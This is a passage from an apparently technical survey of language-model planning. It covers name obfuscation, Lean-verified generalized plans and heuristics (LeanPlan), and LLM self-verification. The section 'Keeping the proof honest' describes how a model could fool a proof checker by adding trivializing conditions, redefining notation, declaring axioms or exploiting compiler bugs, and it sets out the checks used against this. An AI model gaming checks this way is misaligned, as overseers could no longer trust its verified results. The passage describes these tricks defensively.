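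A model can still recognise a familiar domain under random names, as Corrêa and colleagues report Gemini 3.1 Pro did with some of the renamed domains. If it recognises Blocksworld, for example, it can recall the standard recipe of putting every block on the table first. This ability is useful, but it means that a good score under random names doesn't show how well the model would plan in a domain that nobody has written about.

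A more controlled experiment is *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which separates the structural difficulty of a task from the effect of its names. The team took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. The states, the legal moves and the shortest plans stayed the same throughout. Qwen 2.5-72B gave these results:

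| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions but never declined to answer, and only the names can account for the change. The experiment is small, with 95% confidence intervals of 52–80% for the first row and 26–55% for the last. Qwen 2.5 is also an old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

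Debnath and colleagues also found that structural difficulty is easy to estimate. A traditional heuristic that ignores delete effects and adds up the estimated number of actions needed for each goal ranked tasks almost in order of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93. Predicting where a language model will fail is harder. The team used simpler structural scores, such as the number of objects, to send tasks that looked easy to Qwen and the rest to a classical planner. This combination solved at most 73% of the tasks in any domain, whereas the planner alone solved them all. After the team adjusted the cut-off using 140 of Qwen's past results, the combination solved 99% or more with the best structural score. A developer therefore has to test a model on a domain to know when to trust it there.

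Misleading names may be harder for recent models than random strings. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to predict the state of a game after several steps. Renaming lowered the scores only slightly, but ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules did more harm than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found a much larger effect. When names were deliberately misleading, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini failed on many easy tasks that they could solve with random words. R1 could usually work out what the names stood for when asked, and it planned well once it had the translated version. So it could understand the domain, but often failed to do that and plan at the same time.

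These findings matter in practice because real task descriptions are full of product codes, abbreviations and words with a special local meaning. A classical planner treats all these terms alike, but a language model's success rate can change when someone renames a database column.

### Other tasks and newer models

Language models also plan fairly well from descriptions in plain English. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks and checked the answers against PDDL models that the language models were not given. The best combination of language model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request without clearly improving the results. This suggests that the choice of language model now matters more than the kind of prompt engineering Sel and colleagues proposed.

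The same models did much worse when they had to act step by step and an illegal action ended the attempt. The best score fell to 40%. Acting should never be harder than writing a plan in this test, because an agent can ask for the full description, write a plan and then carry it out. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

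Direct planning also compares well with some of the translation methods from the previous section. When Laule and colleagues had DeepSeek v4 Flash write plans directly, it solved fewer tasks than their own system did. But two older translation pipelines using the same model did far worse than either, solving 45.3% and 34.9% of tasks, partly because some of their PDDL was invalid.

Some tests of models released since Gemini 3.1 Pro involve very different kinds of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) uses puzzles about topological relations, such as whether one thing encloses another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored the classical planners on PDDL tasks, averages 4.2% on the planning puzzles, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Progress is fast, but Astra's score falls from 82% on the easy puzzles to 18% on the hard ones, and people solve nearly all the easy ones.

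*Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tests planning from images, in tasks where several cars must reach their destinations without getting in each other's way. Seven of the nine models solve at most 10% of the hard tasks. Weak models often fail to connect a car to its destination. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 59% of the failed first answers come from the way the cars interact, which resembles the problem in the Sussman anomaly, where achieving one part of the goal interferes with another. Low scores on spatial tasks may partly reflect trouble reading the scene, so they don't contradict the results in PDDL. But they do show that a high score on eight competition domains is weak evidence of planning ability in general.

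### What the final filter provides

High coverage is evidence of completeness in practice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage is about as high as a strong classical planner's. But high coverage doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the next task. For example, GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, then failed on seven of them when the names in them were changed.

A larger perfect score would not settle the matter either. A model that fails on a share q of tasks will still solve 360 randomly chosen ones in a row with probability

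(1 − q)³⁶⁰.

If a model fails each task independently with probability q, its chance of solving all 360 tasks is (1 − q)^360, which is 5% when q is 0.83%. Even a perfect score on all 360 would therefore be compatible with a failure on about one task in 120, and the calculation covers only tasks from the same generator.

Soundness still comes from VAL, which separates Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans from its failures on the other 115 tasks. When LAMA fails, more time and memory may help, because its search continues through the remaining states. When Gemini fails, a user can only try again, with no guarantee that another attempt will succeed.

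A simple way to get both soundness and completeness is to run the model first, check its plan with VAL, and start a classical planner if the check fails. The combination is sound if VAL and the planner are, and complete if the planner is. The model also finds plans in domains like Spanner, where the planner's search takes too long. This works only for tasks with a formal description. Without one, the model can still propose a plan, but VAL cannot check it.

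Corrêa and colleagues say they don't mean to claim that language models can replace planners. Corrêa and Pereira have since used frontier models differently. In LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics and their proofs for ten domains from the same competition.

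## Proving the guarantee by machine

Most domains have infinitely many tasks, so testing cannot cover them all, but a mathematical proof can. Some researchers therefore have the language model write a program and a proof that the program works on every task in a domain.

A proof assistant is software for stating theorems and writing their proofs in a formal language. Most of the recent work uses Lean, which is also a programming language, so a theorem can refer directly to the program it is about. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof, whoever wrote it. This setup resembles LLM-Modulo with the kernel as the verifier, but the kernel checks one program per domain instead of one plan per task.

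### Verified planners before language models

People were proving planning software correct long before language models could help. Abdulaziz and Lammich built their validator in Isabelle/HOL, an older proof assistant, starting from a formal definition of part of PDDL. They then published the definitions in *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020) for others to reuse, along with definitions for Fast Downward's internal language. Abdulaziz and Koller verified a validator for temporal planning, in which actions take time.

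Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified a large part of a planner. Their program turns the question "Is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a logical formula. An existing solver looks for a solution to the formula, and the program turns any solution back into a plan. They proved that the formula has a solution whenever a plan with at most h steps exists, which is completeness up to that length. They also proved that every plan the program recovers from a solution is valid, which is soundness.

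They also used their program to test Madagascar, a well-established planner that works in a similar way but has no proof of correctness. In at least 24 tasks, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution even though a short enough plan existed. VAL cannot catch such a mistake because there is no plan for it to check.

The verified program was about ten times slower than Madagascar and often ran out of memory. Abdulaziz and Kurz also stress how much work verification takes, and cite an operating-system kernel whose proofs grew with the square of the size of its code. If language models can write the proofs, people will be spared much of this work.

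### One program for a whole domain

A generalized plan is a program that produces a plan for any task in a domain, usually by following a fixed procedure instead of searching. In Spanner, for example, the worker walks from the shed to the gate, picks up every spanner on the way and then uses a different one on each nut. A program with two loops can do this for three nuts or 3,000. As with Thought of Search, the developer pays for the language model only once per domain.

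In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write such programs in Python. GPT-4 summarised the domain, proposed a strategy "without using search" and then wrote the code. The team ran the code on small training tasks and sent any errors back to GPT-4, including VAL's advice on invalid plans, for up to four rounds. They did this ten times in each of seven domains and tested each final program on 30 larger tasks.

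The programs solved between 60% and 100% of the test tasks in five domains, but only 10% in Spanner and 1% in Miconic. GPT-4 usually failed to account for the one-way corridor in Spanner, and it had trouble with Miconic tasks that have several buildings, each with its own lift. A program nearly always solved either all of the test tasks or none of them. If it solved its training tasks, it nearly always solved the test tasks too, even when those were ten times as large.

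Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, noticed that a program based on a wrong strategy will also be wrong, so they tested the strategy before generating any code. The model wrote the strategy as pseudocode and followed it to write plans for six small tasks. The validator VAL checked the plans, and the model used the errors to correct the pseudocode before turning it into Python.

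The programs generated with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 82% of the tasks on average across 17 domains, compared with 56% for Silver and colleagues' original method. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. Generating all the programs cost about $5.50. A conventional search with the FF heuristic solved more tasks (98%), but the best programs were at least as fast on 97% of the tasks that both solved.

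The team then inspected the perfect programs by hand and concluded that they solve every task the benchmark's instance generators (programs that create random tasks in a domain) can produce. The programs can fail on other solvable tasks. The Ferry programs, for instance, fail if a car is already on the ferry at the start. The Miconic programs use a floor's name to determine which building it is in, so renaming the floors breaks them.

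Their completeness is therefore relative to a set of tasks defined only in the generator's code. The analysis also depended on experts reading every program without missing anything.

### Turning PDDL into Lean

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues replace this reading with a proof that Lean checks. First, an ordinary program, not a language model, converts the PDDL domain into Lean. It turns each object into a number and each predicate into a function that returns true or false. If C is object 2 and A is object 0, the Blocksworld fact on(C, A) becomes on(2, 0) = true.

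Each action becomes two functions, one that tests the preconditions and one that returns the next state. For the walk action in Spanner, the first function checks that the worker is at the starting point and that a link leads from there to the destination. The second returns a state in which the worker is at the destination and no longer at the starting point.

Two more functions deal with whole plans. ValidPlan(π, s) holds if, starting from state s, every action in plan π is applicable when it is reached. runPlan(π, s) computes the final state, applying each action even if its preconditions fail. A plan is therefore valid only if ValidPlan holds and the final state satisfies the goal.

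The theorem also needs an exact definition of the tasks it covers, because no program can solve a task that has no plan. In Spanner, the constraints require at least as many spanners as nuts, a path without loops, nuts that are all loose at the start, and a goal of tightening all of them. In Blocksworld, the constraints must exclude impossible starting states in which block A is on block B and B is on A.

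People write these constraints, using the instance generators and example tasks as a guide. If the constraints admit even one unsolvable task, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. Stein, Jain and colleagues left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because specifying which of their tasks are solvable was not straightforward.

### One theorem for both properties

The generalized plan is a Lean function, solve(s, g), which takes an initial state s and a goal g and returns a plan. The theorem is:

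for all s and g, if ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g), then

ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) and SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g).

In words, the program returns a valid plan for every task that meets the constraints.

Stein, Jain and colleagues call this completeness, but the theorem also establishes soundness, because the plan must be applicable and reach the goal. One proof therefore covers both properties, which LLM-Modulo has to get from different parts of its system. Lean also requires evidence that a function terminates before accepting a proof about it, so the program cannot run forever on a difficult task.

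For Spanner, the proof has to show that the worker reaches the gate with every spanner and never runs out of them. The second part follows by induction, because each tightening uses up one spanner and one loose nut, so if there are enough spanners before it, there are enough afterwards. The first part is awkward because the program limits the walk to as many steps as the task has objects, to guarantee that it ends, and the proof must show that this is always enough.

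Soundness and completeness hold only for tasks that meet the constraints. The Spanner program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote ignores the goal and tightens every loose nut, skipping any for which no usable spanner is left. For a task with three nuts and two spanners, it would return an invalid plan. A user who isn't sure that a task meets the constraints should still run VAL on the plan.

### Writing and repairing the proofs

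The team checked the strategies from the earlier study and corrected them where necessary before using them, so the experiment tests coding and proving more than inventing strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a Lean program for each of 13 domains. Each program needed at most one revision before VAL accepted its plans for six small tasks.

The proofs were harder. The researchers supplied invariants, which are facts that hold in every reachable state (for example, that each nut is either loose or tightened). The model first had to prove that no action breaks them. It then wrote a complete proof of the theorem and rewrote the whole proof if Lean rejected it, up to six times.

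This worked in seven domains. In the other six, the model replied at once that the proof was too complex to write in one go. The team then let it write a sketch made up of smaller results, called lemmas, and leave some of them unproved at first. Lean checked the sketch piece by piece, and the model repaired only the piece that had failed. This produced complete proofs for five of the six remaining domains:

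| Domain | Method | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Lemmas and other declarations it wrote for the proof | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | whole proof | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | whole proof | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Hiking | whole proof | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery | whole proof | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Grippers | whole proof | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | whole proof | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | whole proof | 4 | 17 | 27 |
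| Miconic | sketch | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | sketch | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | sketch | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Spanner | sketch | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | sketch | 45 | 66 | 54 |

The exception was Transport, whose program nobody has proved complete. It may well be complete, since it solved every easy and medium test task from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition. Rovers is perhaps the most impressive success, because no Python program in the earlier study had solved more than 60% of its test tasks.

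### Keeping the proof honest

A model may satisfy a proof checker without proving the intended theorem. It could add a condition that makes the theorem trivial, or redefine the notation so that the same statement means something else. It could also declare the missing result as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Some of Lean's programming features, and bugs in its staged compilation, might also let a false proof bypass the kernel's checks.

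Stein, Jain and colleagues use four checks against this. Their system rejects code that changes how Lean reads later code, and confirms that the final file contains the theorem exactly as they wrote it. It also checks that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Finally, it rebuilds everything from scratch and runs Lean's separate proof checker on the result.

Proving the theorem by machine does not protect against bad constraints. If the constraints contradicted each other, no task would meet them, and the theorem would be true but useless. The people who write the constraints therefore have to check that the tasks they care about meet them.

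### Proving a heuristic instead of a plan

Generalized plans suit only domains that a fast program can solve. Silver and colleagues expect search to remain essential where no simple program exists, as in Sokoban. The programs also tend to produce plans with unnecessary steps. On tasks for which an optimal planner found the shortest plan, the best DeepSeek programs of Stein, Hodel and colleagues produced plans that were on average 43% longer than the shortest.

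Pereira and colleagues therefore keep the search and have the model prove something about the heuristic. Their planner, LeanPlan, looks for optimal plans, which have the lowest total cost. Every action in their tests costs 1, so an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. LeanPlan uses A\* search, which adds the lowest known cost of reaching each state to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. It then continues from the state with the lowest sum.

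Let h(s) be the estimate for state s, and let h\*(s) be the true cost of the cheapest plan from s, or infinity if there is none. The heuristic h is

- admissible if h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s, so that it never overestimates;
- goal-aware if h(s) = 0 for every goal state s;
- consistent if h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′.

With an admissible heuristic, any plan A\* returns has the lowest possible cost. If A\* were about to return a plan of cost 10 when one of cost 8 existed, some state on the cost-8 plan would still be in the queue. The cost of reaching that state plus its estimated remaining cost would be at most 8, because an admissible heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. A\* would therefore have continued from that state first.

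Admissibility is hard to prove directly, because h\*(s) depends on every possible plan from s. The other two properties each concern a single state or a single action, and together they imply admissibility. Take any plan with actions a₁ to aₙ that passes through the states s₀ to sₙ. Applying consistency to one action after another gives

h(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + h(s₁) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + h(sₙ).

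The last term, h(sₙ), is zero because sₙ is a goal state. The estimate h(s₀) is therefore no higher than the cost of any plan from s₀, including an optimal one.

### The heuristic for Miconic

In Miconic, one action moves the lift to any other floor, and each passenger has to board and later leave. GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic considers only passengers who have not yet been served:

h = 2W + R + F.

W is the number of passengers still waiting, each of whom must board and leave. R is the number already in the lift, who only have to leave. F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit to collect or drop off passengers, not counting its current floor.

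Suppose the lift is on floor 1. Ann is waiting on floor 2 and wants to go to floor 3, and Bob is waiting on floor 3 and wants to go to floor 2. A shortest plan has seven steps:

| Action | W | R | F | h | Steps really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| move to floor 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Ann boards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| move to floor 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann leaves | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
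| Bob boards | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| move to floor 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first estimate is one too low because the heuristic counts floor 2 once, although the lift has to stop there twice. An admissible heuristic may underestimate like this.

The heuristic is consistent if no action lowers h by more than 1. When a passenger boards, W falls by 1 and R rises by 1, so 2W + R falls by 1. F stays the same because boarding happens on the current floor, which F leaves out. When a passenger leaves, R falls by 1, and F again stays the same. When the lift moves, W and R don't change, and F falls by at most 1 because the lift reaches at most one of the floors counted in F. At the goal, all three numbers are zero, so the heuristic is also goal-aware.

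In Lean, the arithmetic for boarding fits on two lines:

```
theorem boarding (w r : Nat) :
    2 * (w + 1) + r = 1 + (2 * w + (r + 1)) := by omega
```

Here w is the number of passengers still waiting afterwards, r is the number who were already in the lift, and omega is a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic. Most of the work is in proving that the program's counts change in this way whenever the boarding action takes place.

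That requires assumptions about the task, such as that each passenger starts on at most one floor and has exactly one destination. In LeanPlan, the model writes these assumptions as tests that the planner runs on every new task before it searches. If a task fails a test, LeanPlan does not use the heuristic. The tests have exposed an error in the competition's training data, where one Floortile task marked a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it.

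### LeanPlan against Scorpion

GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a coding agent that could build the proofs and run the planner on training tasks, but had no access to the test tasks. A separate program then checked the result. It rejected new axioms and Lean commands that skip a proof, rebuilt everything, and confirmed that the assumptions held for every training task. This last check also rules out assumptions that no task can meet.

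The heuristic also had to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expand fewer states on the tasks both solved. Otherwise, the model could have returned zero for every state, which is admissible but gives the search no guidance.

The agent produced a heuristic with an accepted proof for all 13 domains, ten from the 2023 competition and three new ones. It took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain and tried about ten versions of each heuristic. Each planner then had 300 seconds of processor time and 8 GiB of memory per task, with 90 test tasks in every domain:

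| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| Competition total | 221 | 281 |
| Orrery (new) | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns (new) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (new) | 7 | 22 |
| New-domain total | 51 | 67 |

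Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tasks. The heuristic for that domain discards any state from which the worker can no longer collect enough spanners. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still solved 209 tasks to Scorpion's 191, though Scorpion solved more in four competition domains. The new domains had never been public, so the model could not have memorized heuristics for them. In Qubit Routing, where a planner has to bring pairs of quantum bits next to each other on a chip, LeanPlan solved three times as many tasks as Scorpion.

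The heuristics also stay useful on tasks far larger than those in training. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task of their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13. The usefulness of the heuristics had to be tested by experiment, because the proof guarantees only that they are admissible at any size.

LeanPlan rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, because they failed the assumption tests. Scorpion solved one of the three. More varied training tasks might have shown that the assumptions were too narrow before the heuristic was accepted.

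The verified search itself performs almost as well as Scorpion's. When both planners searched without guidance, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion 166, although LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long on the competition tasks both solved. LeanPlan also avoids some proofs by checking results. In Sokoban, for example, it computes tables of distances with breadth-first search. The model didn't prove this code correct, so LeanPlan tests whether each finished table has the properties required for the proof, and replaces the table with zeros if it doesn't.

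Pereira and colleagues note a similar planner by Gregor Behnke and colleagues, who formalised A\* and standard heuristics in Lean and had a language model write several of the proofs. Those heuristics work for any domain, whereas LeanPlan's agents invent and prove a new one for each domain.

### What users still have to trust

A machine-checked proof reduces what users have to trust but doesn't eliminate it. A bug in Lean's kernel could let an invalid proof through, and a bug in its compiler or runtime system could make a correct program behave incorrectly. Users of LeanPlan also have to trust the parser that reads the PDDL files and the Lean definitions of what a PDDL action does. If those definitions were wrong, the theorem would hold for a language slightly different from PDDL.

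The same applies to the proofs by Stein, Jain and colleagues, which a Python converter links to PDDL. The team argues in ordinary mathematics that the conversion preserves the meaning of every task, but Lean doesn't check that argument.

Tests can still help with these unproved parts. VAL accepted every plan in the LeanPlan experiments, and all planners that solved the same task found plans of equal cost. A serious error in LeanPlan's parser or definitions would probably have caused a disagreement on at least one of the 348 tasks it solved. But such comparisons cannot reveal a mistake in the PDDL description.

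LeanPlan's theorems guarantee that every plan it returns is valid and, at any realistic length, optimal, but they don't guarantee that a problem is unsolvable when LeanPlan finds no plan. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so it uses 2⁴⁰ in place of infinity and discards any state with an estimate that high. Such a state has no plan shorter than 2⁴⁰ steps but could have a longer one, so when the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. Proving that none exists takes a different kind of evidence. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a verified checker for such evidence, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents one for temporal planning.

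## Whether a language model can do the checking itself

Every guarantee described so far depends on a program that is not a language model. VAL checks the plans in LLM-Modulo, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs in LeanPlan. Somebody has to write such a program, and most everyday tasks don't have one. If the language model could check plans itself, developers wouldn't have to write one. The first point on which the five positions differ is whether it can.

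### Why checking should be easier

Optimists rely on the point from complexity theory in the first section that checking a plan is much easier than finding one. They argue that a model that plans badly could therefore still check plans well, notice its mistakes and correct them.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, reply that complexity theory describes algorithms, so a task's theoretical difficulty hardly matters if a model answers by recalling something similar from its training data. Checking is easy only for a system that carries out the steps of the check. For the faulty Blocksworld plan from the first section, those steps are recording that handempty becomes false after unstack(C, A) and looking up its value before pick-up(B), and a model that judges only whether the plan looks plausible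 does neither.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, with 100 tasks of each kind. Besides the 24 Game and the two versions of Blocksworld, they used graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a separate prompt asked it to check the answer and criticise it. If it found a fault, it tried again with the full history in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the team replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier, which either named the first error or reported only that the answer was wrong. They also asked the original question repeatedly, with no history or feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

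| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Verifier, bare rejection | Verifier, first error | 15 separate tries | 25 separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on every task except ordinary Blocksworld, while the sound verifier always helped. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Blocksworld was an exception, since naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Taking the most common of 15 answers, with no verifier, gave almost the same scores as a single answer.

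GPT-4's errors as a checker explain the pattern:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 was almost a sound verifier, but only because it rejected nearly everything. It rejected the few valid plans it had proposed and ended with later, worse ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, it accepted most of the valid plans but also many invalid ones. At those rates, if 40% of the proposed plans are valid, about a quarter of the plans it accepts are invalid.

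The written criticisms were unreliable too. In graph colouring, GPT-4 objected to connections that did not exist. In the 24 Game, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

Other models of the time struggled when the rules were partly unstated. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 to judge travel plans from the TravelPlanner benchmark. Half the plans were good and half were bad, and the models were right only 46% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. On simpler fitness plans, they were right 84% and 82% of the time.

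### What a small error rate costs

A checker can be right about 95% of the time and still be nearly useless as a filter. Suppose that 5% of the candidate plans are valid, and that the checker accepts all of them but also 5% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts the 50 valid plans and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 invalid ones. The share of accepted plans that are valid is

50 / (50 + 47.5) ≈ 51%.

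Generating more candidates doesn't raise this share. It only makes it more likely that the checker will accept something:

| Tries allowed | Returns a valid plan | Returns an invalid plan | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 100 | 51% | 49% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 49% | under 0.1% |

With a sound verifier, a hundred tries would produce a valid plan 99.4% of the time, and the verifier would never accept an invalid one. The imperfect checker could accept only about one in 1,900 invalid plans if 99% of the plans it accepts are to be valid.

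If the two checks made independent mistakes, checking each plan twice would reduce the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.25%, and 95% of the accepted plans would be valid. But two calls to the same model are likely to share some mistakes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in programming. They let models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries.

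The team also scored each system by adding a point for a correct program and subtracting a penalty for a faulty one. Under this scoring, the best number of tries was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. Tasks that need many tries tend to be harder, so an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the point for a correct one, the best number of tries for some weak models was zero.

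### Making the model run the check

The strongest evidence for self-critique comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). It used the same kind of loop as Stechly and colleagues, but its prompt told the model exactly how to check a plan. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to follow the same procedure as VAL, looking up each action's preconditions, testing whether they held, and writing out the resulting state.

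On 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, up to ten rounds of self-critique raised the share of valid plans from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote of five separate checks raised it to 89.3%, and replacing the model's own check with VAL raised it to 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld.

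To find out which instructions mattered, the team removed them from the checking prompt one after another. They used 1,000 tasks with up to seven blocks:

| Checking prompt | First plan valid | Valid after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions and the PDDL domain | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the PDDL domain | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% |

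The last prompt still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, yet almost all of the benefit disappeared. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result as support, because a language model can check plans much better than the earlier experiments suggested, but only when it actually works through the check.

The two methods also differ in soundness, which the final scores don't show. When VAL checked the plans, the system failed on 8.5% of the smaller tasks, but the user would know which ones. With self-critique and voting, 10.7% of the tasks ended in an invalid plan, and in many of those cases the model had declared the plan correct. Bohnet and colleagues report that false acceptances were the most frequent error and that false rejections were very rare.

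The gap between self-critique and VAL was also wider on some larger tasks. With up to seven blocks, self-critique without voting reached 79.5% on the test set and VAL reached 92.7%. In a disguised version of Blocksworld, self-critique with voting reached 37.8% and VAL reached 37.3%, so the main obstacle there was writing a valid plan.

Bohnet and colleagues argue that self-critique is valuable because most planning tasks of interest have no external verifier. But their best prompts included the full PDDL domain, which the external verifier VAL also needs to check a plan. On a task without a formal description, the model would first have to work out the rules, as in Li and colleagues' travel test.

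A theoretical result helps explain why writing out the states matters. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, will check longer plans correctly after being trained to check short ones. Under a formal model of training, they prove that it can learn to do so in "well-formed" domains, where every effect of an action changes something.

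In such a domain, the network can determine whether a fact holds by counting. It starts with 1 if the fact held initially and 0 otherwise, adds 1 for every action that adds the fact, and subtracts 1 for every action that deletes it. The four Blocksworld actions in the first section meet the condition. In the faulty plan, handempty starts at 1 and falls to 0 after unstack(C, A), so pick-up(B) cannot be applied.

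Counting fails when an action can add a fact that is already true. If someone presses "on" twice and then "off" once, the count is 1 but the lamp is off. The network has to find the last action that affected the lamp. Sarrof and colleagues' theory predicts that transformers will not learn to do this in a way that carries over to longer plans, and their experiments support the prediction. Writing down the state after each action avoids the difficulty in principle, because the model then only has to look at the latest state.

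### Reasoning models as checkers

Models trained to reason at length make far fewer checking errors. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 could tell if plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5, even at a low reasoning setting, 99.6%.

The published figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected 32% of the valid ones. GPT-5 wrongly accepted about 0.5% and wrongly rejected about 0.4%. The share of accepted plans that are valid also depends on how often the planner produces valid candidates. If half of the candidates are valid, 99.5% of the plans GPT-5 accepts are valid. If 5% of the candidates are valid, 92% of the accepted plans are. On a task so hard that only one candidate in a thousand is valid, about five out of six accepted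 plans would be invalid.

Ramani and colleagues tried to improve on direct judgement by having the language model translate each plan into input for a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal system has a given property. With GPT-5, this method gave no answer for 6.9% of the plans and was right on 95.9% of the rest. The model checker is reliable, but the translation introduced more errors than GPT-5 made when it judged the plans directly.

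Smaller models remain much weaker. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Its statistical analysis groups checking a plan with judging whether an action is applicable and predicting the next state. This group of skills improves with larger models and longer reasoning, which fits GPT-5's success.

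The same study trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. The activations therefore contain some information about validity that the models don't use in their answers, though 66% is far too low for a filter.

### Verifiers trained for the job

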